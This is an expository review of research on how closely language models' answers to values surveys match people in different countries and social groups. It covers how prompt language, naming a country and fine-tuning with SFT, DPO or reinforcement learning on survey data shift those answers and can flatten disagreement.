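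When a prompt doesn't say whose perspective to take, a model may answer as a person or as software. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté put 63 survey questions to ten models, and with one version of the prompt that specified no perspective, the models switched between the two. Asked how important leisure time is, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", with the explanation that an artificial intelligence doesn't need leisure. Only 55% of GPT-4's replies to this version were usable. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté excluded this version from their main analysis and used one that asked for the perspective of "a human". Most earlier studies had specified no perspective, so some published default answers probably mix the two kinds.

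When prompted to take the human perspective, the ten models gave very similar answers, whether they came from the United States, Europe or China. They were fairly neutral on most subjects and progressive on a few, such as social tolerance. Of the 11 countries compared, they agreed most with the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

### Models made in China and India

Chinese regulators require the country's models to embody socialist values, which makes Chinese models a good test of whether a model's origin matters. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, with ten American ones. It used 19 World Values Survey (WVS) questions about whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and casual sex are ever justifiable, and a 36-item questionnaire on moral concerns such as care, loyalty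 and purity. Each model answered 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese. About 5,200 people provided the human answers to the WVS questions and about 1,000 to the moral questionnaire, split roughly evenly between China and the United States.

Haslett and colleagues first removed each respondent's general tendency to give high or low ratings, then measured how similar each model's answers were to each person's. After the first step, this measure amounts to a correlation. Every model they could score was more similar to Americans than to Chinese people, though five models refused some of the WVS questions and were excluded from that part. On the WVS questions, similarity was about 0.30 lower to Chinese respondents than to Americans. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones, and on the moral questionnaire the models' origin made no detectable difference.

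The WVS result is stronger evidence than the moral questionnaire result. On the questionnaire, even the average Chinese answer was slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese respondents, so a model that matched the Chinese average perfectly would also have seemed to lean slightly towards Americans. But all 20 models leaned that way by much more than this.

Four questions contributed most to the WVS gap. Chinese respondents considered homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than Americans and the models did, and corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits more justifiable. On homosexuality, the Chinese models were if anything slightly more permissive than the American ones, which is hard to explain as a deliberate attempt to give them Chinese values.

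*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compares models' answers to 144 World Values Survey questions with data from 66 countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for agreement with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, but only 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt. China was not among its closest matches. The average of all countries' answers was even closer to Chile's than the model's answers were, so Chile's high score mostly reflects how typical Chilean opinion is. Compared with that average, DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well, some other developed countries better, and most countries worse.

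DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors sell their models around the world, so they may have little reason to aim for Chinese values. Models built for one country's users are a stricter test. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six such models for India with six global models, including GPT-4o and the models that some of the Indian ones were built from. The Indian models have 7 to 24 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

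None of the 12 models fell in the same quarter of the Inglehart–Welzel map as India. When the prompt named no country, the United States was closer to India on the map than any of the models trained for Indian users were.

Agarwal and colleagues then took 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans clearly disagree. For each model $m$ they calculated

$$\text{lean}(m) = \frac{\text{Sim}(m, \text{India}) - \text{Sim}(m, \text{US})}{1 - \text{Sim}(\text{India}, \text{US})},$$

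where Sim is 1 minus the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The numerator is positive if the model's answers are closer to Indian opinion and negative if they are closer to American opinion. The denominator is the distance between the two countries. A model's distances from two countries cannot differ by more than the distance between those countries, so the result always lies between −1 (as American as possible) and 1 (as Indian as possible).

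No model leaned significantly towards India. Sarvam-M, the most capable of the Indian models, scored −0.22, further towards the United States than the Mistral model it is based on. The Indian models Krutrim-2 and Nanda also leaned towards the United States, and the remaining three scored close to zero before the researchers divided the scores by the distance between the two countries. A score near zero is weak evidence of balance, since a model that answers at random may also be equally far from both countries. Two of these three, Airavata and Gajendra, performed close to chance on a separate test of etiquette, so their scores near zero may be mostly noise.

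One question asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 53% of respondents called it very or somewhat good, compared with 17% in the United States. Sarvam-M assigned 98% probability to "very bad", which 63% of Americans and 17% of Indians chose. Its answer is far from Indian opinion, but whether its developers should try to close the gap is a separate question, since many people, including many Indians, would prefer a model that opposes military rule.

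Training for India did not reliably improve knowledge of Indian customs either. On 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian culture, Sarvam-M answered 79% correctly and the Mistral model it was built from answered 81%. On questions about whether someone's behaviour would be acceptable in India, the Mistral model scored 61% and Sarvam-M scored 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. In one scenario, a dinner guest passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians would consider disrespectful. The Mistral model identified the mistake, but Sarvam-M called the behaviour acceptable.

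To see whether this matters in ordinary use, Agarwal and colleagues asked 115 Indians to write short texts about a favourite festival, food and public figure, and an email asking their boss for a holiday. Some wrote without help, while others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. For food and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. It suggested pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey, much as GPT-4o did. For festivals, Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. When one participant wrote about India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue, an American Fourth of July custom.

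The finished texts differed less than the suggestions. Agarwal and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its content and style, then measured its similarity to what Indians wrote unaided. Average similarity was slightly higher for people who used Sarvam-M, the Indian model (0.575), than for people who used GPT-4o (0.559). This measure reflects wording and subject as well as any values the text expresses, and people could reject suggestions they disliked. The study is therefore better evidence of what the models suggest than of how they change their users.

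The Indian models are small, and several are adaptations of older Western ones. A much larger model trained mainly on text written by Indians might behave differently. For now, neither where a company is based nor which users it targets reliably predicts whether its model's default answers will match local values.

### Which people in a country the models agree with

Comparisons between countries don't show whether a model agrees with, for example, Bulgarians in general or mainly with those who have a degree and a comfortable income. *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, a Ghent University study, addresses this with the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. The researchers put the survey's questions on values and opinions to ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. They asked each question 20 times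 in English, without a persona, and kept each model's most common answer. They then scored each pair of person and model from 0 to 1, based on how many steps apart their answers were.

Averaged over the models, agreement was higher with people who had more education, higher incomes and professional jobs. Respondents who felt most comfortable on their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who struggled most. The gap between religious groups was larger. Protestants scored highest, 0.051 above Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, who scored lowest. The gap between Sweden, the best-matched country, and Bulgaria, the worst, was larger still at 0.090.

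These gaps could overlap, since Sweden has a different mix of incomes and religions from Bulgaria. The Ghent researchers therefore gave more weight to underrepresented groups, so that every country had roughly the same social make-up. If social differences explained the national ones, this should have brought the countries much closer together, but it barely changed the spread between them. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation across countries fell only from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

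They also tested how well a statistical model could predict a person's agreement score from their country and social factors. Country alone explained 7.3% to 27.8% of the variation between individuals, depending on the language model, and mostly between 15% and 22%. Fifteen social factors, including education, income, occupation, religion, age and gender, together explained no more than country did. Country and social factors combined explained more than either alone, at 27.8% to 42.8%. More than half of the variation remained unexplained for every language model, so two people with the same nationality, education, income and religion can still differ greatly in how far a language model agrees with them.

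The result also depends on what the researchers count as values. The survey includes 21 questions based on Schwartz's theory, each describing an imaginary person and asking how similar the respondent is. On these questions, country alone explained much less for most models than it did on the full set, and much less than the social factors did. The full set adds opinions on subjects such as European integration, climate change and same-sex couples, where national politics and media probably have more influence. A study based on such opinions will therefore make nationality look more important than a study of what people care about in their own lives.

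A model can have high overall agreement in this study without representing Europeans well, because an answer near the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.745, compared with 0.581 for GPT-5.5, but it also tended to choose the middle of the scale, like the bland models discussed earlier. The questions were all in English. The study also covers only Europe and Israel, and the balance between country and social background may be different elsewhere.

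The Ghent results mean that the persona "a Bulgarian person" leaves out a great deal, such as whether the person is a devout pensioner in a village or a student in Sofia. For questions about personal values, describing what the person cares about might well be more useful than giving a nationality, although the study did not test personas.

### Asking in the local language or naming the country

A developer who wants a model to give answers typical of people in Japan can ask in Japanese, name Japan in the prompt, or do both. Asking in Japanese might be enough by itself, because most Japanese text comes from people in Japan and the question might bring out opinions from the Japanese text the model was trained on.

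Rigouts Terryn and Bulté designed their study to separate the effect of the prompt's language from the effect of naming a country. They paired 11 countries with their main languages, including Egypt with Arabic, Brazil with Portuguese and India with Hindi, and had native speakers check the translations. In one version of the prompt, only the language changed, and the model answered from a general human perspective. In another, they told the model in English to reply "from the perspective of a [country adjective] person". A third version combined the local language with the named country. Including repeated runs, they collected 332,640 answers from 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

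Changing the language altered the models' answers about as much as naming a country did, but the changes often had little to do with how people in those countries differ. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté correlated the models' scores with human scores across countries. On Hofstede's individualism dimension, the average correlation was 0.36 when only the language changed, 0.78 when an English prompt named the country, and 0.59 when the prompt did both. On indulgence, the correlations were 0.02, 0.66 and 0.35, in the same order. Across all their questions, they conclude that naming the country improves agreement more than changing the language, and that doing both is no better than naming the country in English.

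The effect of language also varied widely between models. With language alone, the correlation on individualism ranged from −0.31 for Mistral Large to 0.79 for GPT-4o, while with the country named in English every model reached at least 0.58. With only 11 countries, a correlation of 0.36 for a single model could easily arise by chance. Hofstede's national scores are public, so the high correlations for country prompting may partly reflect memorisation.

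Earlier studies of prompt language produced conflicting results. One study that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté review found better agreement when an older version of ChatGPT was prompted in the local language. Researchers at Anthropic tried Russian, Turkish and Chinese and found no consistent improvement.

The language of a prompt can also bring in influences other than public opinion. Il Post describes a study published in Nature in 2026 that tested models in 38 languages. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its language favoured the government's positions, compared with answers in English. Asking in the language of a country with little press freedom may therefore produce more of what its media are allowed to print, which could differ from what its people think.

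### Why two studies of language disagree

Liu and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion about language. They tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, on ten countries and eight languages. They started with three kinds of English prompt: one that named no country, one that told the model to pretend to be from the country, and one that also gave five examples of how people there had answered other questions. They then translated each prompt, and they report that translation was effective in more than 82% of the 240 combinations of prompt, model and country.

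Rigouts Terryn and Bulté had a model choose one answer as a person would, while Liu and colleagues had it state what percentage of people would choose each option, for example 31% for the first and 4% for the second. Stating percentages is closer to describing a population than to answering as one of its members. It also lets the model show disagreement within a country, which a single choice cannot do.

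They also score the answers differently. Liu and colleagues divide the Wasserstein-1 distance between the model's percentages and the human ones by its largest possible value, and subtract the result from 1:

$$\text{closeness} = 1 - \frac{W_1}{n-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of answer options. They average this over all the questions for one country. It rewards a model for getting near that country's answers, whether or not the model tells countries apart. A correlation across countries rewards a model for putting them in the right relative positions, even if all its answers are too high or too low.

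Suppose people in three countries give average answers of 2, 4 and 6 on a ten-point question, and a model gives 7, 8 and 9 when an English prompt names each country. The model's answers correlate perfectly with the people's averages, although they are off by five, four and three points. If translating the prompt lowers every answer by two points, the model's answers become 5, 6 and 7, which are closer in all three countries. A study that measures distance would count three improvements out of three, but one that measures correlation would find no benefit from translation because the correlation was already perfect.

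The share of successful cases also says little about the size of the gains. These are the closeness scores for the two countries that Liu and colleagues report in most detail:

| Model and country | English, no country named | Local language, no country named | English, country named | Local language, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models, China | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
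| Average of eight models, Germany | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| GPT-5, China | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.895 | 0.898 |
| GPT-5, Germany | 0.883 | 0.880 | 0.913 | 0.913 |

On average for these two countries, asking in the local language worked about as well as naming the country, though Liu and colleagues describe language as more effective than existing methods. Doing both worked better still. The results for GPT-5, the newest model they tested, came much closer to what Rigouts Terryn and Bulté would predict. Naming the country helped considerably, and translating the prompt then added 0.003 to the score for China and almost nothing for Germany. When the prompt included examples of German opinion, however, translation raised GPT-5's score from 0.898 to 0.922.

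Translation may help partly because it changes the questions. People in Germany answered the WVS in German, and its translations don't always mean quite the same as the English version. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté note that the English questionnaire asks about "having casual sex", the German one about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic one about sex outside marriage. A model that reads the German version is answering the same question as people in Germany did, so its answers could move closer to theirs without any change in whose values it expresses.

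Two of the studies described earlier also tried both methods, and found small effects. In the comparison of Chinese and American models, matching the language to the respondents' nationality raised similarity on the WVS questions by 0.042 on average, and matching the persona raised it by 0.038. Both effects are much smaller than the gap of about 0.30 between the two nationalities. For the Indian models, lean on the 94 opinion questions was measured on a scale from −1 to 1. Telling the model that it was an average person in India changed the lean by 0.02 on average, and translating both the question and the instructions into Hindi changed it by 0.06.

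Asking the Indian models questions in Hindi moved them 18% closer to India on the cultural map, but it also moved them closer to the United States. A study that measured only the distance to India would have counted this as cultural adaptation.

These results support naming the country in the prompt, especially with newer models. Using the local language may also help, but this needs testing for each model and country. Better prompts may help more than these studies suggest, since most of the studies named the country in a single sentence. Khan and colleagues cut the models' distance from human answers by about two thirds by using a program to search for better wording and examples.

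### What a prompt leaves unchanged

An instruction to speak for a country is part of the prompt and does not change the model's weights, so the default answers return once the instruction is removed. A good result from country prompting is therefore evidence that a model can imitate a population, but it is not evidence of a lasting change in the model's values.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that, on average, models' answers to the WVS questions varied between countries about as much as people's did, but often on different questions. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.59 for people. For models, it was 0.29 when an English prompt named the country and 0.10 when only the prompt's language changed. On abortion, the figures were 0.45, 0.18 and 0.07. The models gave homosexuality high ratings in most settings,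 including many where people gave it low ones. On these subjects, the models' default views seem to persist even when they are speaking for someone else.

At other times the models exaggerated the national role they were given. When a question mentioned an ideal job, Gemini, speaking as a Dutch person, said it wanted to organise bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama, speaking as a Russian, began several replies with "Comrade". The survey scores would not show this, because the researchers extracted only the number from each reply.

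A developer can put a country instruction in the system prompt, a standing instruction that ordinary users do not see. The model's defaults stay the same, but its users always get answers produced under that instruction. Agarwal and colleagues tried this in their writing experiment, where a further group of participants used Sarvam-M with a system prompt stating that it was assisting an Indian user.

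With the instruction, the first food, festival or public figure that the model suggested was Indian in every case, but the prose around it hardly changed. It still read like a brochure for foreign visitors, with dishes that had "spices that tell a story" and offered "contentment in every bite", and festivals that were vibrant and joyful. The finished texts were about as similar to unaided Indian writing as those of people who had used Sarvam-M without the instruction (0.578 against 0.575, a difference well within chance). The researchers judged for themselves whether a description sounded foreign, which is partly subjective. But the instructed model would have scored perfectly on a test that only counted Indian foods and festivals.

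## What training on a country's survey answers changes

Training, unlike prompting, changes a model's weights. Researchers turn survey records into hundreds or thousands of short examples, each pairing a question with the answer the model should give. After training, models usually match more people's answers, but they also tend to give the same answer for nearly everyone. Whether the training has worked therefore depends heavily on how success is measured.

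### From a survey record to a training example

A training example pairs a prompt with a target, which is the answer that training should make more likely. The prompt contains a survey question and its answer options, often after a line that names a country or describes a person. People in the same country give different answers, so researchers have to choose what to use as the target. They can use one respondent's answer, the average or most common answer in a group, or the percentage of respondents who chose each option.

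In *CultureLLM*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a training set from only 50 WVS questions on seven topics. They represented each of nine cultures with the average answers from one or two countries, such as Jordan and Iraq for Arabic culture. On whether men make better political leaders than women, the target answer was "Strongly agree" for the Arabic model and "Disagree" for the English one, which used American answers.

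Fifty examples were too few for consistent gains, so Li and colleagues made more by rewording the questions and keeping the answers fixed. GPT-4 reworded each question, and a filter removed versions whose meaning seemed too different, leaving five per question. Replacing words with synonyms then gave two variants of each, for a total of 500. The filter was loose enough that one published rewording turns the goal of making one's parents proud into a goal "to bring vanity to my parents". Even so, 50 human raters rated a sample of the rewordings 4.60 out of 5 on average for similarity to the originals. Results were best with about 500 added examples and worse with 1,000, possibly because the model had begun to overfit the 50 underlying answers.

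Training GPT-3.5 this way cost about $6 per model. Li and colleagues then tested the models mainly on recognising offensive language, hate speech, spam and similar content in 59 collections of text. The trained models scored 8.1% higher than GPT-3.5 on average, and about as high as GPT-4. However, a model's ability to recognise an insult in Arabic is only indirect evidence that it agrees with Arab values.

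The evaluation also included 65 open-ended questions related to the survey topics. Gemini Pro, acting as the judge, rated the trained models' answers above GPT-3.5's for eight of the nine cultures. GPT-3.5 often gave long, neutral replies, while the trained models took clear positions. A judge that favours clear positions would rate the trained models higher even if those positions didn't match the culture's views.

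### How training uses the examples

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the loss for one example is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the target answer and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives it. If that probability is 0.1, the loss is 2.3, and if it is 0.9, the loss is 0.1. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. Most of these studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter.

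For preference optimisation, Ziaei takes the respondent's own answer as the preferred one and a different answer, given by someone else to the same question, as the rejected one. The loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO) is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, $p_0$ is the model before training, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A smaller setting of $\beta$ lets the model move further from $p_0$.

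### More correct answers, less disagreement

Ziaei's study (September 2026) is the most thorough test of how this training changes a model's answers. It covers five WEIRD countries (Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States) and seven others (Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria). Ziaei trained models on up to 100,000 respondent-question pairs from 15 WVS questions and tested them on 10,000 pairs from six other questions.

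Each prompt described the respondent in about 60 words. One described a 68-year-old Australian man who is strongly traditional, respects authority, generally trusts others and is deeply attached to his Roman Catholic faith, all details taken from his own survey answers. A developer would rarely know this much about a user, so the test is easier than ordinary use.

The table shows the main results. The first model, Tulu 3, is an open model that the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1. A perfect result would be a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0 and a dispersion retention of 1.

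| Model and training | Accuracy | Wasserstein-1 distance | Dispersion retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B, before survey training | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, before survey training | 38.4% | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, SFT | 52.9% | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, DPO | 53.0% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, reinforcement learning for exact matches | 38.6% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
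| Qwen 3.5 9B, reinforcement learning for popular answers | 47.5% | 0.84 | 0.21 |

After DPO, Tulu 3 was the most accurate model Ziaei tested. Before survey training, it was less accurate than a rule that always gives the most common answer to each question (52.6%). Afterwards, its accuracy was about halfway between that rule's and that of a rule that always gives the most common answer in the respondent's country (63.2%). The country rule was still more accurate, even though neither rule uses any information about the individual.

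Training also reduced the Wasserstein-1 distance to human answers in every SFT and DPO run. Ziaei fairly concludes that the models' answers became less spread out but closer to human answers overall. If a model starts far from a country's typical answer, moving towards it can reduce the distance by more than the lost spread increases it.

Part of the accuracy gain comes from an overlap between the personas and the test. WVS researchers had used two of the six test questions, on male political leaders and on homosexuality, to calculate the value orientation stated in each persona. Without those two questions, Tulu 3's accuracy rose from 58.7% to 64.2%, a gain of 5.5 points instead of 8.2, and its dispersion retention fell from 0.50 to 0.43.

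For Qwen, almost all of the gain came from two questions, which asked whether homosexuality and a man beating his wife are ever justifiable. SFT raised accuracy from 9.9% to 60.6% on the first and from 18.5% to 58.4% on the second. Accuracy changed little on three of the other four questions and fell from 31.9% to 24.1% on the one about male political leaders. The training set contained a question in the same format, on whether divorce is justifiable, so Qwen may mainly have learned how people use that ten-point scale rather than how a given person thinks.

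### Why the majority answer wins

Suppose 100 people in Kenya share the same persona, and on one question 70 choose answer A and 30 choose answer B. As in the earlier example of a divided country, a model scores higher on accuracy by ignoring the minority. If it always answers A, it gets 70 right, while if it answers in the true proportions, it gets 58 right on average.

Over these 100 people, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, which preserves the disagreement. The disagreement disappears when the researcher takes the model's most likely answer, as Ziaei does in the main results. Squared error would drive the model towards each persona's average answer, but the SFT loss does not, contrary to Ziaei's argument. The results are consistent with this, since SFT reduced the spread of Qwen's answers only slightly.

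DPO is more likely to remove the minority answer from the probabilities themselves. In the example, A is the preferred answer in 70 pairs and B in 30. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\cdot)$ equals 0.7, so the expression in square brackets must equal $\ln(0.7/0.3)/\beta$. With Ziaei's $\beta$ of 0.05, that is about 17, which means the model would have to multiply the odds of A over B by $e^{17}$, or more than 20 million. A single pass through the data moves the model in that direction, though it stops far short, so a 70–30 split among people can become near-certainty in the model.

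This would also explain why raising the sampling temperature does so little. At a temperature of 1, answers are drawn from the model's own probabilities, so a model that gives one answer a probability of 0.97 will choose a different one only about three times in a hundred. When Ziaei raised the temperature from 0 to 1, only 3.7% of Tulu 3's answers changed, and its dispersion retention went from 0.50 to 0.51. For Qwen after DPO, 7.1% of answers changed and the spread rose from 0.62 to 0.65, but the distance to human answers stayed at 0.73, so the extra variety was probably noise. Ziaei did not inspect the trained models' probabilities directly or try temperatures above 1.

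### Whose disagreement disappears

After training, Tulu 3 kept 70% to 87% of the spread in people's answers in the five WEIRD countries, but only 60% in China, 55% in Brazil, 33% in Bangladesh, 28% in Indonesia, 25% in Kenya, 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria. Yet its accuracy was higher for Indonesia (68.2%), Ethiopia (66.5%) and Nigeria (60.9%) than for the United States (53.1%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model represents Indonesians and Ethiopians especially well.

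A model that gives one answer per persona inevitably loses some spread, because people with the same persona disagree. Ziaei estimated that a model giving every persona's true average answer would retain 0.31 of the spread on average across countries. The tested model retained less than the country's own estimate for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, and about twice the estimate for the WEIRD countries. Ziaei concludes that the model ignores differences between Nigerians that their personas do reveal. That may be right, but a model that gives each persona's most common answer can also fall below the estimate. If most people with each persona in a country choose the same option, such a model will show no spread.

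How much the loss matters depends on the question. Nearly everyone says family is very important, so a model that always agrees misrepresents few people. When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the trained Tulu 3 answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents in the 11 countries with data, but Kenyan respondents' average answer was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Most developers would want an assistant to answer "never" when asked for its own view. But a charity that used the same model to estimate attitudes in Kenya would wrongly conclude that everyone there already rejects wife-beating.

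GPT-4o, which had no survey training, also answered "never" every time. Ziaei attributes the uniform answers to training that rewards socially desirable responses. Survey training doesn't always make answers uniform. Qwen's answers to the question kept a human-like spread after both SFT and DPO.

### Much of the spread was gone before survey training

The developers of Tulu 3 published the model at several stages, so Ziaei could trace when the disagreement disappeared.

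| Stage | Accuracy | Dispersion retention, WEIRD countries | Dispersion retention, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained only | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Tulu 3 after general SFT | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Tulu 3 after general DPO | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Tulu 3 (DPO stage) after survey training | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

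General SFT raised accuracy by only 0.9 points. It also removed about half the spread and opened the gap between WEIRD and other countries, which survey training later widened. The pretrained Llama model had the smallest distance to human answers of any model in the study, at 0.52, slightly less than the 0.55 that Tulu 3 reached after survey training.

The pretrained model is not necessarily a better simulator. Its answers varied more than people's did and were on average 1.12 steps from individual respondents' answers, compared with 0.78 for the survey-trained Tulu 3. It also needed a different prompt because it had not learned to follow instructions, which may have affected the comparison. The gap between countries isn't universal. In the Qwen models, it never exceeded 0.08, whether the model was untrained or had been through SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning for exact matches.

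### Attempts to keep the disagreement

Reinforcement learning has a model produce several answers to each prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Ziaei first gave Qwen full marks for matching the respondent exactly and deducted points for answers further away, but almost nothing changed. Ziaei attributes this to the randomness of human answers, which gives the model no consistent direction. That can't be the whole explanation, since the models trained with SFT and DPO learned from equally random answers.

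To teach the model the distribution of answers, Ziaei then divided each answer's popularity in the country by that of the most common answer and used the result as its score. Dispersion retention fell to 0.21. In the 70–30 example, answering A every time averages the maximum score of 1, while answering in the true proportions averages 0.83. A reward that scores answers one at a time will usually favour the majority answer. Rewarding disagreement would require scoring a whole batch of answers together.

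The simplest remedy Ziaei tried was to have Tulu 3 with survey training answer for 95% of respondents and Qwen without survey training answer for the other 5%. On the 8,005 pairs reserved for this test, dispersion retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and the distance fell from 0.54 to 0.51, but accuracy dropped from 58.3% to 57.0%. Nigeria's spread rose from 0.13 to 0.36.

This recovery may be less meaningful than it looks, because a few extreme answers can greatly increase a standard deviation. If 95 people answer 1 on a ten-point scale and five answer 10, the standard deviation is 1.96. Nigerians' real answers on wife-beating have a similar standard deviation, 1.99, but their average is higher and they are spread very differently across the scale. The second model was right only 39% of the time, so at least some of the variety it added was probably noise. The small fall in distance suggests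 some of it was useful.

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, adjust the model's probabilities instead. They point out that raising the temperature on an ordered scale also pulls the average answer towards the middle. If a model's probability is concentrated on option 1 of 10, any flattening has to raise its average. They therefore use

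$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T} e^{b r_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the model's original probability for option $k$, $r_k$ is the option's value and $T$ is the temperature. They choose $b$ so that the average stays the same, and choose $T$ using human answers to other questions. This brought the spread much closer to that of real populations without moving the averages. They tested it on models that they had only prompted, so it might not work as well after DPO has made a model nearly certain. It also can't reveal which people hold the minority view.

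Researchers can also train on the percentages themselves. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, ask how someone from Andorra would describe their interest in politics. The target is the actual result: 15% very interested, 29% somewhat, 28% not very and 28% not at all. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_k h_k \log\frac{h_k}{p_k},$$

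where $h_k$ is the share of people who chose option $k$ and $p_k$ is the model's probability for it. The loss reaches zero only when the two match for every option. With enough respondents, ordinary SFT on individual answers would have the same best solution. The main practical difference is that Cao and colleagues read off all the probabilities, where most studies keep only the top answer.

Training on survey answers brought all seven models that Cao and colleagues tested closer to human answers, but much of the gain did not depend on the country named in the prompt. For one Llama 3 model, Jensen–Shannon similarity to human answers rose from 0.613 to 0.823. When the prompt named a random country instead, the trained model still scored 0.786. Across the seven models, between about half and nine tenths of the improvement remained when the prompt named the wrong country.

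Part of this is legitimate, because people in different countries often answer alike and a model has to learn what survey results generally look like. Training also made the models more sensitive to the country. Giving them the wrong country name worsened their results by at most 0.014 before training and by between 0.015 and 0.037 afterwards. Their predictions still differed less from country to country than real answers do.

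In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on the distribution of people's answers to 3,362 survey questions and reduced the gap to human answers by up to 46% compared with other methods. These distributions are a good target for a model that predicts polls, but they are less obviously useful for an assistant, which normally has to give each user one answer.

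### Differences between cultures shrink too

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, measured how much answers differ between countries, whereas Ziaei mainly measured disagreement within them. They trained six small models on WVS answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, then tested them with personas based on 80 people per country. For each question, they compared the answers of personas from different countries. On a scale where 0 means identical answers, real people's answers scored 37.9. The models' answers scored 17.5 to 31.2 before training, and all scored below 11 afterwards. The models' agreement with respondents rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points over the same training.

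The trained models gave the most common human answer more often than people did, and used little more than one option per question, while people used 3.61. A model's usual answer wasn't always the most common human one. After training without American and Australian data, a Qwen model usually answered a question about attendance at religious services with an option that only 6% of people had chosen.

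Zhang and colleagues used SFT, which barely reduced the spread in Ziaei's experiment. Zhang's team used far smaller training sets and measured a different kind of variety. Either difference might explain the contrast.

A developer could try to keep cultures apart by training a separate adapter for each. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, did this for ten cultures, using the survey data and augmentation method from *CultureLLM*. The training examples contained only a question and an answer, so the culture was in the choice of adapter and not in the wording. They then tested every adapter on offensive-language tasks from every culture. If adapters learn something specific, the Korean one should do best on Korean texts. Their distinctiveness score is

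$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}},$$

where $M_{j,i}$ is the score of culture $j$'s adapter on culture $i$'s texts. It equals 1 when no adapter beats a culture's own.

With survey data alone, Llama 3.1 scored 0.76, Gemma 2 scored 0.81 and Qwen 2.5 scored 0.92. In Llama, the Spanish adapter, trained on answers from Mexico and Argentina, was the best for eight of the ten cultures, including Arabic, Bengali and German. On Arabic texts, the Arabic adapter scored only 42% as high as the Spanish one.

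Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that survey training makes the adapted models more alike. The Llama results show no advantage for a culture's own adapter, but the score can't show that the adapters are alike. Ten identical adapters would all tie for first place and get a perfect 1, so Qwen's 0.92 could mean either that its adapters are well specialised or that they hardly differ.

Adilazuarda and colleagues' results also weaken the case for *CultureLLM*'s gains on the same kind of task. Survey training slightly lowered the average offensive-language score of each of the three instruction-tuned models (from 30.0 to 28.0 for Llama). It raised the score of a pretrained Llama model from 23.8 to 27.2, while invalid replies fell from 20% to 15%. They suggest that the training mainly taught models to answer in the required format.

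Survey training can also affect abilities unrelated to culture. On a multiple-choice test of subjects such as biology and mathematics, the instruction-tuned Llama model scored 45.4 before survey training and between 40.1 and 46.1 afterwards, depending on the culture. The pretrained version scored 35.1 before survey training, but 19.7 with the Turkish adapter and 48.7 with the Bengali one. The gap between the two adapters can't plausibly come from differences in how much biology or mathematics the survey answers contain, so the adapters may have changed how the model handles multiple-choice questions more than what it knows.

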